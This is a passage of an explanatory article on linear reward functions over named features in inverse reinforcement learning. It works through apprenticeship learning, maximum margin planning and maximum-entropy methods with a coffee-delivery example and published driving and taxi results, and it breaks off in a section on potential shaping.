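# Linear reward functions over named features: what learned weights tell a robot designer

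## What is a linear reward function over named features?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. A delivery robot might lose one point for every metre it drives and fifty for every collision. A linear reward function is among the simplest kinds. The designer names a few measurable quantities, called features, and the reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a number called its weight. In many robot-learning methods, an algorithm infers the weights from a person's demonstrations or choices between alternative behaviours and gives them to the designer.

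Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why reward weights are hard to write by hand. A driver balances following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could write down weights that captured driving well. They reported that engineers in industry often adjusted reward functions by hand until the robot behaved as intended. Showing the robot how to drive is easier than specifying those weights. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour.

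### States, trajectories and weights

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, including the robot's position, the positions of the people nearby, and whether the cup is full. It also has a set of actions, and for each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

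A feature is a function that takes a state and returns a number, such as the distance to the nearest person. With k features, φ(s) stands for the list of their k values in state s, and the weight vector w is a list of k weights. The reward for being in that state is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Features may also depend on the action. Abbeel and Ng wrote their method for features of states alone but noted that extending it to actions causes no extra difficulty.

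The reward for a whole trajectory ξ is the sum over its states. The weights are the same at every moment, so they come out of the sum, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, write the result as

R(ξ) = w·φ(s⁰) + w·φ(s¹) + … + w·φ(s^T) = w·φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) is the running total of each feature. Suppose a robot checks its surroundings twice a second, and one feature equals 0.5 whenever a person is within a metre and 0 otherwise. The total of that feature over the run is the number of seconds the robot spent close to someone.

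Some useful features of a trajectory are not sums over its states. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) measures a car trip by quantities such as its duration, its cost in dollars and its peak acceleration. Peak acceleration is a maximum, so no fixed reward per state adds up to it. The reward for the trip can still be linear in peak acceleration if the designer computes that feature from the whole trajectory.

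A policy can produce many different trajectories, because the world is partly random, so its worth is an average. Abbeel and Ng also discount the future: they multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

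The last symbol, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls these the "expected feature count" and mentions a third name, successor features. The derivation implies that two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward under every weight vector, however different they look to someone watching the robot.

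Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the reward of every trajectory and the value of every policy by that number. This doesn't change how they rank, so the best behaviour stays the same.

Because of this, Shi and Knox treat a weight vector only as a direction, a point on a sphere of radius 1, which leaves n weights with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Merker and colleagues cap the length of the vector at 1, and Abbeel and Ng cap the sum of the absolute weights. Arora and Doshi state a broader rule, that adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. The part about constants holds when all runs last equally long or never end. If a robot's runs end at delivery, an extra point for each second would give it a reason to deliver late.

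### The Boltzmann choice rule

People do not always choose the option with the highest reward, even by their own lights. Most methods that learn from human choices allow for this with the Boltzmann choice rule, the assumption that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant β:

P(ξᵢ) = exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β R(ξⱼ)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options on offer. The constant β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With only two options the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability depends on nothing but β and the difference in reward. If one trajectory is better by 1 unit, a person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time.

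Doubling every weight doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it does change these probabilities. β and w enter the formula only as a product, so doubling w and halving β gives exactly the same predictions. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or answers consistently, and anyone fitting the weights has to set either β or the length of w by convention.

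The rule is a modelling assumption, and researchers do alter it. Merker and colleagues object that the usual version doesn't account for people's limited attention when they compare two robot motions. Their version gives each feature its own β for each question. Setting a feature's β to zero removes that feature from the formula, as though the person had not noticed it.

### Why a weighted sum?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the linear form largely because it made the problem computable. When there are a few hundred states, a reward function is a table with one entry per state, and an algorithm can search over the entries. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the table would be infinitely long, and the algorithm would have to search over arbitrary functions instead. That would require the calculus of variations, which Ng and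 Russell considered a poor basis for an algorithm, according to Juneja's (2020) review of their paper. They restricted the search to weighted sums of d fixed "basis functions", or features, so that only the d weights were unknown.

Restricting the reward to a linear function also keeps the constraints simple. For a fixed policy, the value is w·μ(π), which is linear in the weights. Requiring the demonstrated action to be at least as good as every alternative in a given state therefore gives one linear inequality in the weights per alternative. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, handles large numbers of these efficiently.

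Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Ng and Russell handled two remaining difficulties. Infinitely many states produce infinitely many inequalities, so their algorithm checks a large sample of states. A weighted sum of the chosen features may also be unable to express the true reward, in which case perhaps only all-zero weights satisfy every inequality. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations but penalize them, counting a shortfall twice as heavily in the objective as a gain of the same size.

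Shi and Knox restate this case a quarter of a century later, somewhat more strongly. They say Ng and Russell held linear rewards to be necessary for feasible computation and generally sufficient, with the basis functions capturing any nonlinearity. "Generally sufficient" is hard to reconcile with a penalty that exists because a linear reward can fall short. The claim of necessity is also dated. Arora and Doshi list neural networks among the common forms for a learned reward, and The Gradient's 2018 explainer, *Learning from humans*, cites work dating back to 2015 that fits rewards with deep networks. Shi and Knox have a better reason to use a linear reward. In their method, each answer from a person cuts the space of possible weight vectors with a flat plane, and the geometry that makes this efficient works only if the reward is linear.

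A reward function that is linear in its features can still be nonlinear in the quantities those features measure. A penalty that grows with the square of speed is not linear in speed, but it is linear in a feature defined as speed squared. "Seconds within 1 m of a person" is a nonlinear function of distance, since time spent at 0.99 m counts in full and time spent at 1.01 m does not count at all. If any feature is allowed, linearity is trivial, because every reward function is linear in one feature, namely itself. The linearity assumption therefore constrains the reward only once the list of features is fixed, and most of the designer's judgement goes into choosing that list.

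Linear reward functions are also easier to read than neural networks. Shi and Knox mention in passing that they "offer interpretability". Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter controller whose reward, learned from an expert pilot, covered 24 features. A person can read all 24 weights, which is hardly practical with the millions of parameters in a neural network, but may still not know what those weights imply for the robot.

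Linear reward functions are still used. Merker and colleagues use one for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Its four relevant features are the horizontal distance to a laptop, the horizontal distance to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. The experimenters also include four distractor objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) and set their true weights to zero. Merker and colleagues note that features may be hand-crafted, learned, or obtained from a large language model given a description of the task. Shi and Knox want people with no expertise to be able to build linear rewards, starting from a task description in everyday language.

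### Where the numbers come from

The weights in this literature come mainly from three procedures. Apprenticeship learning, in Abbeel and Ng's version, searches for a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's and produces weight vectors along the way. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations. It applies a Boltzmann rule to whole trajectories and looks for the weights that make the demonstrated ones most probable. Preference queries need no demonstration. A person picks the best of two or more trajectories, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the weights after each answer.

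### Four routes for a cup of coffee

A small invented example makes it possible to check claims about weights by hand. A robot has to carry coffee from a kitchen to a desk and can take one of four routes. Each route has two features: its length in metres, and the number of seconds the robot spends within 1 m of a person. The cost of a route is

cost = a × length + b × seconds,

and the robot takes the cheapest one. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the weight vector is w = (−a, −b). The table gives the costs for a = b = 1.

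| Route | Length (m) | Seconds within 1 m of a person | Cost with a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| D | 14 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

The robot takes route B. With a = b = 10, the costs would be 160, 150, 170 and 165, and it would still take route B.

Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a person whose preferences had exactly these weights would choose B about 58% of the time, A 21%, D 13% and C 8%. With β = 3, the share of B rises to about 94%. A learning algorithm works in reverse, recovering a and b from some of the person's choices.

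Suppose it returns a = 1 and b = 1. The designer would like to learn four things from these numbers. One is the direction of each preference. Both numbers are positive, so long routes and lingering near people add to the cost, and the robot should avoid them, other things being equal. A negative b would make the designer suspect a fault, because the robot would gain by crowding people.

The designer would also like to know which feature matters more. Abbeel and Ng describe the true weight vector as the "relative weighting" between the things a driver cares about, and The Gradient's explainer gives the example of having to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. But equal weights don't necessarily mean equal importance, because a multiplies metres and b multiplies seconds.

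The trade-off rate is the ratio of the two weights. Here b/a = 1, so one second less near a person is worth one extra metre of travel. At that rate, going from A to B is worthwhile because it adds 2 m and saves 3 seconds near a person, but going from B to C is not, because it adds 4 m and saves only 2 seconds.

The designer mainly wants to know what the robot will do, and needs both the two weights and the table to work that out. The answer "route B" came from comparing four particular routes. In a different building, the designer would have to repeat the arithmetic with the same a and b but different numbers.

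## What do the weights found by apprenticeship learning mean?

A demonstration rules out some weight vectors but is consistent with many others. Suppose a person always sends the coffee by route B. Weights of a = 1 and b = 1 explain that choice. So do a = 1 and b = 1.5, under which B costs 16.5 and the next cheapest route, C, costs 17.5. Setting a = b = 0 also explains it, because all four routes then cost 0 and B ties for best. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and every method in this section has some way of handling it.

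### Ng and Russell's linear program

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same linear inequalities as Ng and Russell. These require that, in every state, the demonstrator's action be worth at least as much as each alternative, assuming the demonstrator's policy is followed afterwards. The all-zero reward satisfies these inequalities for every policy, because it makes all actions worth the same.

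Komanduru and Honorio sort problems into three kinds. In the first, only the zero reward satisfies the inequalities. In the second, some nonzero rewards also satisfy them, but the demonstrated policy always ties with some alternative. In the third, infinitely many nonzero rewards satisfy them, and some make the demonstrated policy strictly best. A person who always takes route B gives us a problem of the third kind. A person who always takes route D gives us one of the first kind, because D is optimal only when all the weights are zero.

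Ng and Russell's linear program selects one reward from the many that fit the demonstration. It maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the best alternative, summed over all states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. A cap on the size of each reward stops the gap from growing without limit. The first term favours rewards that make the demonstrated actions clearly better than the alternatives, and the second favours rewards that are zero in most states. Komanduru and Honorio point out that Ng and Russell chose these two criteria to get a unique answer. They prefer to choose the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that makes every gap at least 1.

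The coffee example shows how much the criterion contributes. Suppose a person always chooses B, and a and b are capped at 1. Route B beats A by 3b − 2a, C by 4a − 2b and D by 2a − 0.5b. The smallest of these gaps is largest at a = 0.875 and b = 1, where B beats both A and D by 1.25. These weights imply that a second near a person is worth about 1.14 m of extra travel. The person never expressed that rate, which comes from making B's two closest rivals equally far behind. If λ exceeds 2/3, the penalty outweighs the gap and the program returns zeros.

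### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert, so they did not need to identify one reward function. Their algorithm first estimates the expert's feature expectations, written μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.

1. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
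3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of step 2. The max-margin version solves a quadratic program, an optimisation with linear constraints and one quadratic term. This is the same computation that a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the policies found so far.

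The projection version needs no such solver. It keeps one running point, μ̄, which is a mixture of the feature expectations found so far. After each round it draws a straight line from μ̄ to the newest policy's feature expectations and moves μ̄ to the point on that line closest to μ_E. The next weight vector is then

w = μ_E − μ̄,

and the margin t is the length of w. A mixture of policies is something a robot can carry out. It picks one of the policies at random at the start of a run, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end.

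When the algorithm stops, the designer has a list of policies. For any weight vector of length at most 1, at least one of these policies is no more than ε worse than the expert. The designer can watch the policies and choose one, and with k features never has to watch more than k + 1. Alternatively, the algorithm can compute the mixture of these policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's.

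### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the final mixture π has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. For the true weights, or any others of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a weighted sum of differences can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector. Since the bound holds for every allowed w, it holds for the expert's true w, and nobody has to identify it. The argument doesn't use the weights that the algorithm generated along the way. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may fail to recover the expert's reward function.

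They also bounded the work involved. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

(k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)),

and with probability at least 1 − δ the result holds if the number of demonstrations m is at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ).

Neither bound grows with the number of states. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), and ε(1 − γ) is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of that maximum. With 15 features, a 10% shortfall and 95% confidence, the second formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations.

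In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than that worst-case number. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block, where each move had a 30% chance of failing. A few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. Although Abbeel and Ng generated the true weights for this test themselves, their plots show the reward earned and the distance between feature expectations, which are the quantities the theory is about, and do not compare the learned weights with the true ones.

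### A weight vector made by subtraction

In the projection version, the weights are w = μ_E − μ̄, the expert's feature expectations minus those of the current mixture of policies. A positive weight means the mixture collects less of that feature than the expert does, and a negative weight means it collects more. The vector gets shorter as the match improves and reaches zero when the match is perfect, so small weights mean that the learner is close to matching the expert, not that the expert's preferences are mild. The weights also depend on every policy found earlier, including the random one at the start.

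Someone who alternates between routes A and C travels 13 m and spends 3.5 seconds near another person, on average. With weights written as rewards and undiscounted totals, the first weight vector depends on the starting route.

| Starting route | Weight on length | Weight on seconds near a person | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2.5 | C |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | C |
| C | −3 | 2.5 | A |
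| D | −1 | 1 | A |

Starting from route A, the first weights reward long routes and penalize time near people. Starting from route C, the signs are reversed. In both cases the next round finds the other route, an equal mixture of A and C matches the person exactly, and the weight vector becomes (0, 0). Starting from B takes longer. The first three weight vectors all reward extra distance and extra time near people, while the length of the vectors falls from 1.12 to 0.89 to 0.81.

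No starting route produces a first vector that penalises both features, although one would expect somebody sending hot coffee through an office to penalise both. No positive a and b could make this person's behaviour optimal. The cost of a mixture is the average of the costs of its parts, so the mixture of A and C is cheapest only if A and C tie for cheapest. They cost the same when b/a = 1.2, but B is then cheaper. With a = 1, A and C each cost 17.2 and B costs 15.6. The equal mixture still costs the same as the person's behaviour for every a and b, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds with ε = 0, even though the weights change sign with the starting route.

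The weights are more usable when the person is more consistent. If the person always takes B and the algorithm starts from A, the first vector is (2, −3), which again rewards distance. The second is about (−0.66, −0.79). It penalises both features, and B is the best route under it, so the third vector is zero. A designer could use the second vector, but its trade-off rate of 1.2 m per second depends on the other routes, because it is the rate at which A and C tie. Starting from D gives 1.14 instead. Both rates belong to a wider set under which B is best, and the demonstrations can't distinguish between them.

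### The driving table

Abbeel and Ng's best-known experiment used a highway simulator. The car traveled at 25 m/s, faster than the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the two experimenters drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Five features recorded the car's position, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where zero meant a collision. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style. The experimenters then selected a policy by inspection and published its weights for 6 of the 15 features.

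| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty (hits as many cars as possible) | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane, nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
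| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Every learned car drove recognisably in the style of its demonstration. Although their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights", Abbeel and Ng say the weights mostly make intuitive sense. For example, the nice driver has negative weights for collisions and for leaving the road, and its highest weight is on the preferred right lane. The two nasty drivers have large positive weights on collisions.

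The finer distinctions are less reliable. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, yet the weights for those lanes are 0.0078 and 0.0077. The penalty for leaving the road on the left is about twelve times the penalty for leaving it on the right, although the stated style treats the two alike. During the demonstration, the driver left the road on the right 6.6% of the time and never on the left.

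The five position weights in each row also add up to zero, within rounding. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the shares of time add up to 1 for the driver and for any mixture of policies, and weights made by subtracting a mixture's shares from the driver's must add up to 0. The nasty driver's collision weight of 0.2340 is larger than that driver's collision rate of 0.1167, so the weights can't be a plain subtraction of the printed rates and must also have been scaled. Even with scaling, a positive weight on a lane shows only that the driver used the lane more than the earlier policies did.

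The middle-lane driver spent no time in the lanes on either side during the demonstration, yet the right lane's penalty is nearly twice the left lane's (−0.5099 against −0.2765). If the weights are a scaled subtraction of the earlier policies' behavior from the driver's, this difference comes entirely from the earlier policies, which must have spent more time on the right. The same driver ignored other cars and gets a small positive weight on collisions, 0.0094. This may mean only that someone who never leaves the middle lane hits cars there a little more often than the mixture of earlier policies did, not that the driver liked crashing.

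The "right lane, nasty" driver stayed off the road on the right 71% of the time and came back to hit cars, and the learned car was off the road 73% of the time. Yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the off-road strip beside it, 0.0590 against 0.0564. If the six printed weights were the whole reward, a car would do best to stay in the right lane, where it would get slightly more reward at every moment and the reward for collisions as well. The nine distance weights that the table omits must therefore be what keeps the learned car off the road, so nobody could have predicted its most noticeable behavior from the printed weights.

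### Weights chosen against the learner

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noticed that Abbeel and Ng's bound works in both directions, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does neither much worse nor much better than the expert. At a = b = 1, the person who alternates between A and C has an average penalty of 16.5, and so does the matching robot, although B has a penalty of only 15.

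Their remedy is a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert:

max over mixtures ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The opponent may choose only non-negative weights that add up to 1. The designer must therefore assume which outcomes are good and define each feature so that more of it is better. In the driving example, the collision feature is 0 on contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise. With this information, the learner can beat the expert on every feature at once, and it then does better whatever the true weights are.

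The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the relative weight on features where that policy beats the expert and raises it where the policy does worse. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The method can also run without demonstrations, by looking for the mixture of policies that does best under the weights least favorable to it.

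In the coffee example, B already improves on the person who alternates between A and C, by 1 m and half a second. The learner does slightly better in the game by taking B eleven times out of twelve and C once, which saves two thirds of a metre and two thirds of a second on average. The worst-case weights, 1/3 on length and 2/3 on seconds, are the preferences under which the learner's advantage is smallest. A designer could easily misread them as showing that the person would walk 2 m to spare somebody one second near the robot. The designer also learns nothing new from the signs of the weights, having supplied them.

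Syed and Schapire compared the two approaches in a driving simulator with three features: speed, collisions and leaving the road.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Expert | Projection method | Game-theoretic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | fast | fast | fast |
| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Bad (tries to crash) | Speed | slow | slow | medium |
| Bad (tries to crash) | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
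| Bad (tries to crash) | Off-road events per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

The improvement over the expert depends on getting the signs right. When a designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. If every feature appears in both forms, the learner can no longer gain on all of them at once, and the method goes back to imitating the expert.

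### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) studies route planning for outdoor robots. The training data are maps, each with a demonstrated path. The method looks for the smallest weights, measured by squared length, under which each demonstrated path scores higher than every alternative on the same map by a margin. The margin grows with a loss, defined by the designer, that measures how far the alternative departs from the demonstration. One natural loss counts the places that the alternative visits and the teacher did not. When no weights satisfy every requirement, the method allows violations but penalizes them.

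The designer's choice of loss affects the weights. If the person always takes B and the designer sets the loss of each other route to 1, the smallest weights that give B the required margins are a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, a trade-off rate of 1.14 m per second. If the designer thinks C is a worse mistake than the others and raises its loss to 3, the smallest weights become a = 1.375 and b = 1.25, and the rate drops to 0.91 m per second, even though the person's behavior is the same.

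Other parts of the procedure can also affect the learned weights. The route planner that Ratliff and colleagues used needs strictly positive costs. One way to keep the costs from going negative is to set any weight with the wrong sign to zero during training, so a final weight of zero may come from the planner's requirements, whether or not the teacher cared about the feature. Designers can also pull the weights towards a prior guess, or require one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another. Such a requirement will show up in the learned weights even if no demonstration supports it.

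Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether the demonstrations come from a real reward function. They think feature matching rests on stronger assumptions because, they say, it makes the learner near-optimal for every linear cost function at once, but a matching learner is only as good as the expert under each of those functions. That can be well short of optimal, as with the mixture of A and C, which does worse than B by 1.5 when a = b = 1.

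### Imitation never needed the true weights

A defender of these methods could fairly argue that much of this criticism misses their purpose. Abbeel and Ng set out to reproduce an expert's performance, proved that they could, and reproduced five driving styles from two minutes of each. On this view, if the policy is good, it matters little whether the weight of 0.0590 should have been smaller than the weight of 0.0564. Work beyond the highway supports this argument. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrated trajectories to set the trade-offs for a robotic car in a parking lot, which usually requires careful adjustment by hand.

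The reply holds as long as the robot stays in the environment where the algorithm matched the expert. But Abbeel and Ng learned a reward because of the common view in reinforcement learning that a reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their guarantee does not cover transfer to other environments. A mixture of routes A and C is useless in another building, so the designer would have to reuse the weights there. With the weights (3, −2.5) from the table above, the robot would take the longest detour it could find, provided it met few people on the way.

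Ratliff and colleagues did test transfer. They trained on one region of a map and planned in another, using features from satellite images or laser scans of the terrain. After a single example path that followed a road, the planner kept to roads in the new region, and after an example that kept to the trees, it stayed among trees. The learned paths often matched the teacher's closely. For comparison, a trainer who knew the planner well labelled areas by hand as low, medium or high cost, and the researchers fitted a cost map to those labels. The map looked right to them, but routes planned on it were significantly worse than routes planned with the learned weights.

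## Does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning settle on one set of weights?

The weights that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces depend partly on the policy it starts from. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that matching an expert's feature averages is ambiguous, because many mixtures of policies have the same averages. Their method always selects one distribution over trajectories, but it selects one set of weights only under further conditions.

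### From feature averages to probabilities

Suppose all four coffee routes are open, and a person's trips average 12.4 m in length and 3.2 seconds spent near someone. Quite different habits could produce these averages.

| Habit | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes D | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Never takes C | 12% | 56% | 0% | 32% | 0.94 |
| Maximum entropy | 16% | 58% | 11% | 15% | 1.13 |

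Entropy, −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the most entropy that matches the averages. They argue that any other choice would make some paths more likely than others for reasons the features don't support.

The formula for this distribution comes from a constrained maximisation. Write φ̃ for the expert's average features. We want the largest −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ) for which Σ P(ξ)φ(ξ) = φ̃ and Σ P(ξ) = 1. Attach a multiplier wᵢ to the constraint on each feature i and a multiplier ν to the constraint on the total. Setting the derivative for each P(ξ) to zero gives

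−ln P(ξ) − 1 + w·φ(ξ) + ν = 0,

and therefore

P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′.

This is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, applied to whole trajectories. Here the rule follows from maximising entropy rather than from an assumption about how people choose. The weights are the multipliers, one for each average that the distribution has to match.

### Fitting the weights

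Maximising entropy under these constraints is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w·φ̃ − ln Z(w),

and the derivative of ln Z(w) is the model's own average of the features, so

∇L(w) = φ̃ − Σ P(ξ)φ(ξ).

The algorithm raises a feature's weight if the expert's average for that feature is higher than the model's, and lowers the weight if the expert's average is lower. At the maximum the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

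The problem is convex when each action has only one possible outcome. In any direction u, the second derivative of L is minus the variance of u·φ(ξ) under the model. Variance can't be negative, so L never curves upwards and the search can't get stuck on a false peak. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues don't list them. Instead, they compute the probability of each action in one pass backwards from the end states, then the expected number of visits to each state in one pass forwards.

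Now suppose route D is closed, and the person takes A, B and C with frequencies 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. With a = b = 0, the model gives each route a probability of 1/3 and averages 12.67 m and 3.33 seconds. Both are higher than the person's 12.4 m and 3.2 seconds, so both costs should rise. The person takes B three times as often as A and three times as often as C, so at the exact fit B must be cheaper than each of them by ln 3:

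- against A: 3b − 2a = ln 3
- against C: 4a − 2b = ln 3

The solution is a = 0.625 ln 3 = 0.687 and b = 0.75 ln 3 = 0.824, so one second near a person counts as much as 1.2 m of extra travel. The weights predict that when D reopens, the person will take B on 49% of trips, D on 19%, and A and C on 16% each.

### One distribution, sometimes many weights

Exactly one of the distributions that match the averages has the most entropy. If two tied, an even blend of them would also match the averages and would have more entropy than either. The weights, however, are unique only if no weighted combination of the features has the same total on every available trajectory. If such a combination exists, its variance is zero, so L is flat in that direction and the designer can move the weights along it without changing any probability.

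This can happen with a sensible feature. Suppose the designer adds "metres of progress towards the desk", with weight c. Every route runs from the kitchen to the desk, so all of them make the same progress, say 8 m. The factor exp(8c) multiplies both the numerator and Z(w), so it cancels. The fit is equally good at c = 0 and c = 100, however many trips the designer observes.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey claimed in an extended abstract, also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the method "removes the ambiguity about reward functions" that affects earlier methods, but they granted that the expert's exact reward may be unrecoverable from the data. The two statements are consistent if the first is about behaviour, because the method always assigns each path a probability, even when several weight vectors produce the same probabilities.

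Random outcomes complicate the fit, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of fitting linear rewards exactly. The first maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. The second, which underlies a later method called maximum causal entropy, finds the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, counting entropy as part of the reward. The two give the same answer with unlimited data or when outcomes aren't random. With limited data and random outcomes, they differ by a term that measures whether the observed outcomes were better or worse than expected. This term makes the first objective non-convex, while the second stays convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the second method's squared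 error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, but they weight the error by the curvature of the objective, so error in a direction where the objective is flat doesn't count.

### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. GPS receivers in the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks, and the researchers divided this data into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too roundabout, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips.

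Each path had 22 features. Most measured its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the others counted its turns (straight, left, right, hard left and hard right). The researchers assumed the weights did not depend on the destination, so one weight vector covered every trip by every driver.

They compared the method with three alternatives: the fastest route by expected travel time, Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning, and an action-based model in which the probability of each turn depends on the cost of the best route that remains after it. Each model predicted the driver's path given its start and destination.

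| Model | Distance shared with the driver's path | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

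The maximum-entropy model did significantly better than every other model in the statistical sense, though it led the best action-based version by only about one percentage point of distance. The log-probability gap of 1.06 is more impressive, because it means the maximum-entropy model gave a typical path nearly three times the probability.

Ziebart and colleagues attribute the gap to how action-based models divide probability. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives half to the route that shares no road and a quarter to each of the others. It can also give the routes different probabilities on the return trip, although the roads are the same.

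The learned weights were costs, which the researchers converted to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, each additional road segment costs 1.4 seconds regardless of its length. Costs in seconds are easy to read, but the tests measured how well the model predicted paths, and there were no true costs to compare with the learned ones. Every mile also counts once under road type, once under speed and once under lanes, so the drivers' choices can't determine how to divide a cost common to all miles among the three groups.

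### What a perfect record of the expert leaves open

More demonstrations reduce the error in the averages. They don't remove the ambiguity that remains when an observer knows the expert's policy exactly, with the probability of every action in every state. The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function v that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add γv(s′) − v(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of T steps the additions telescope:

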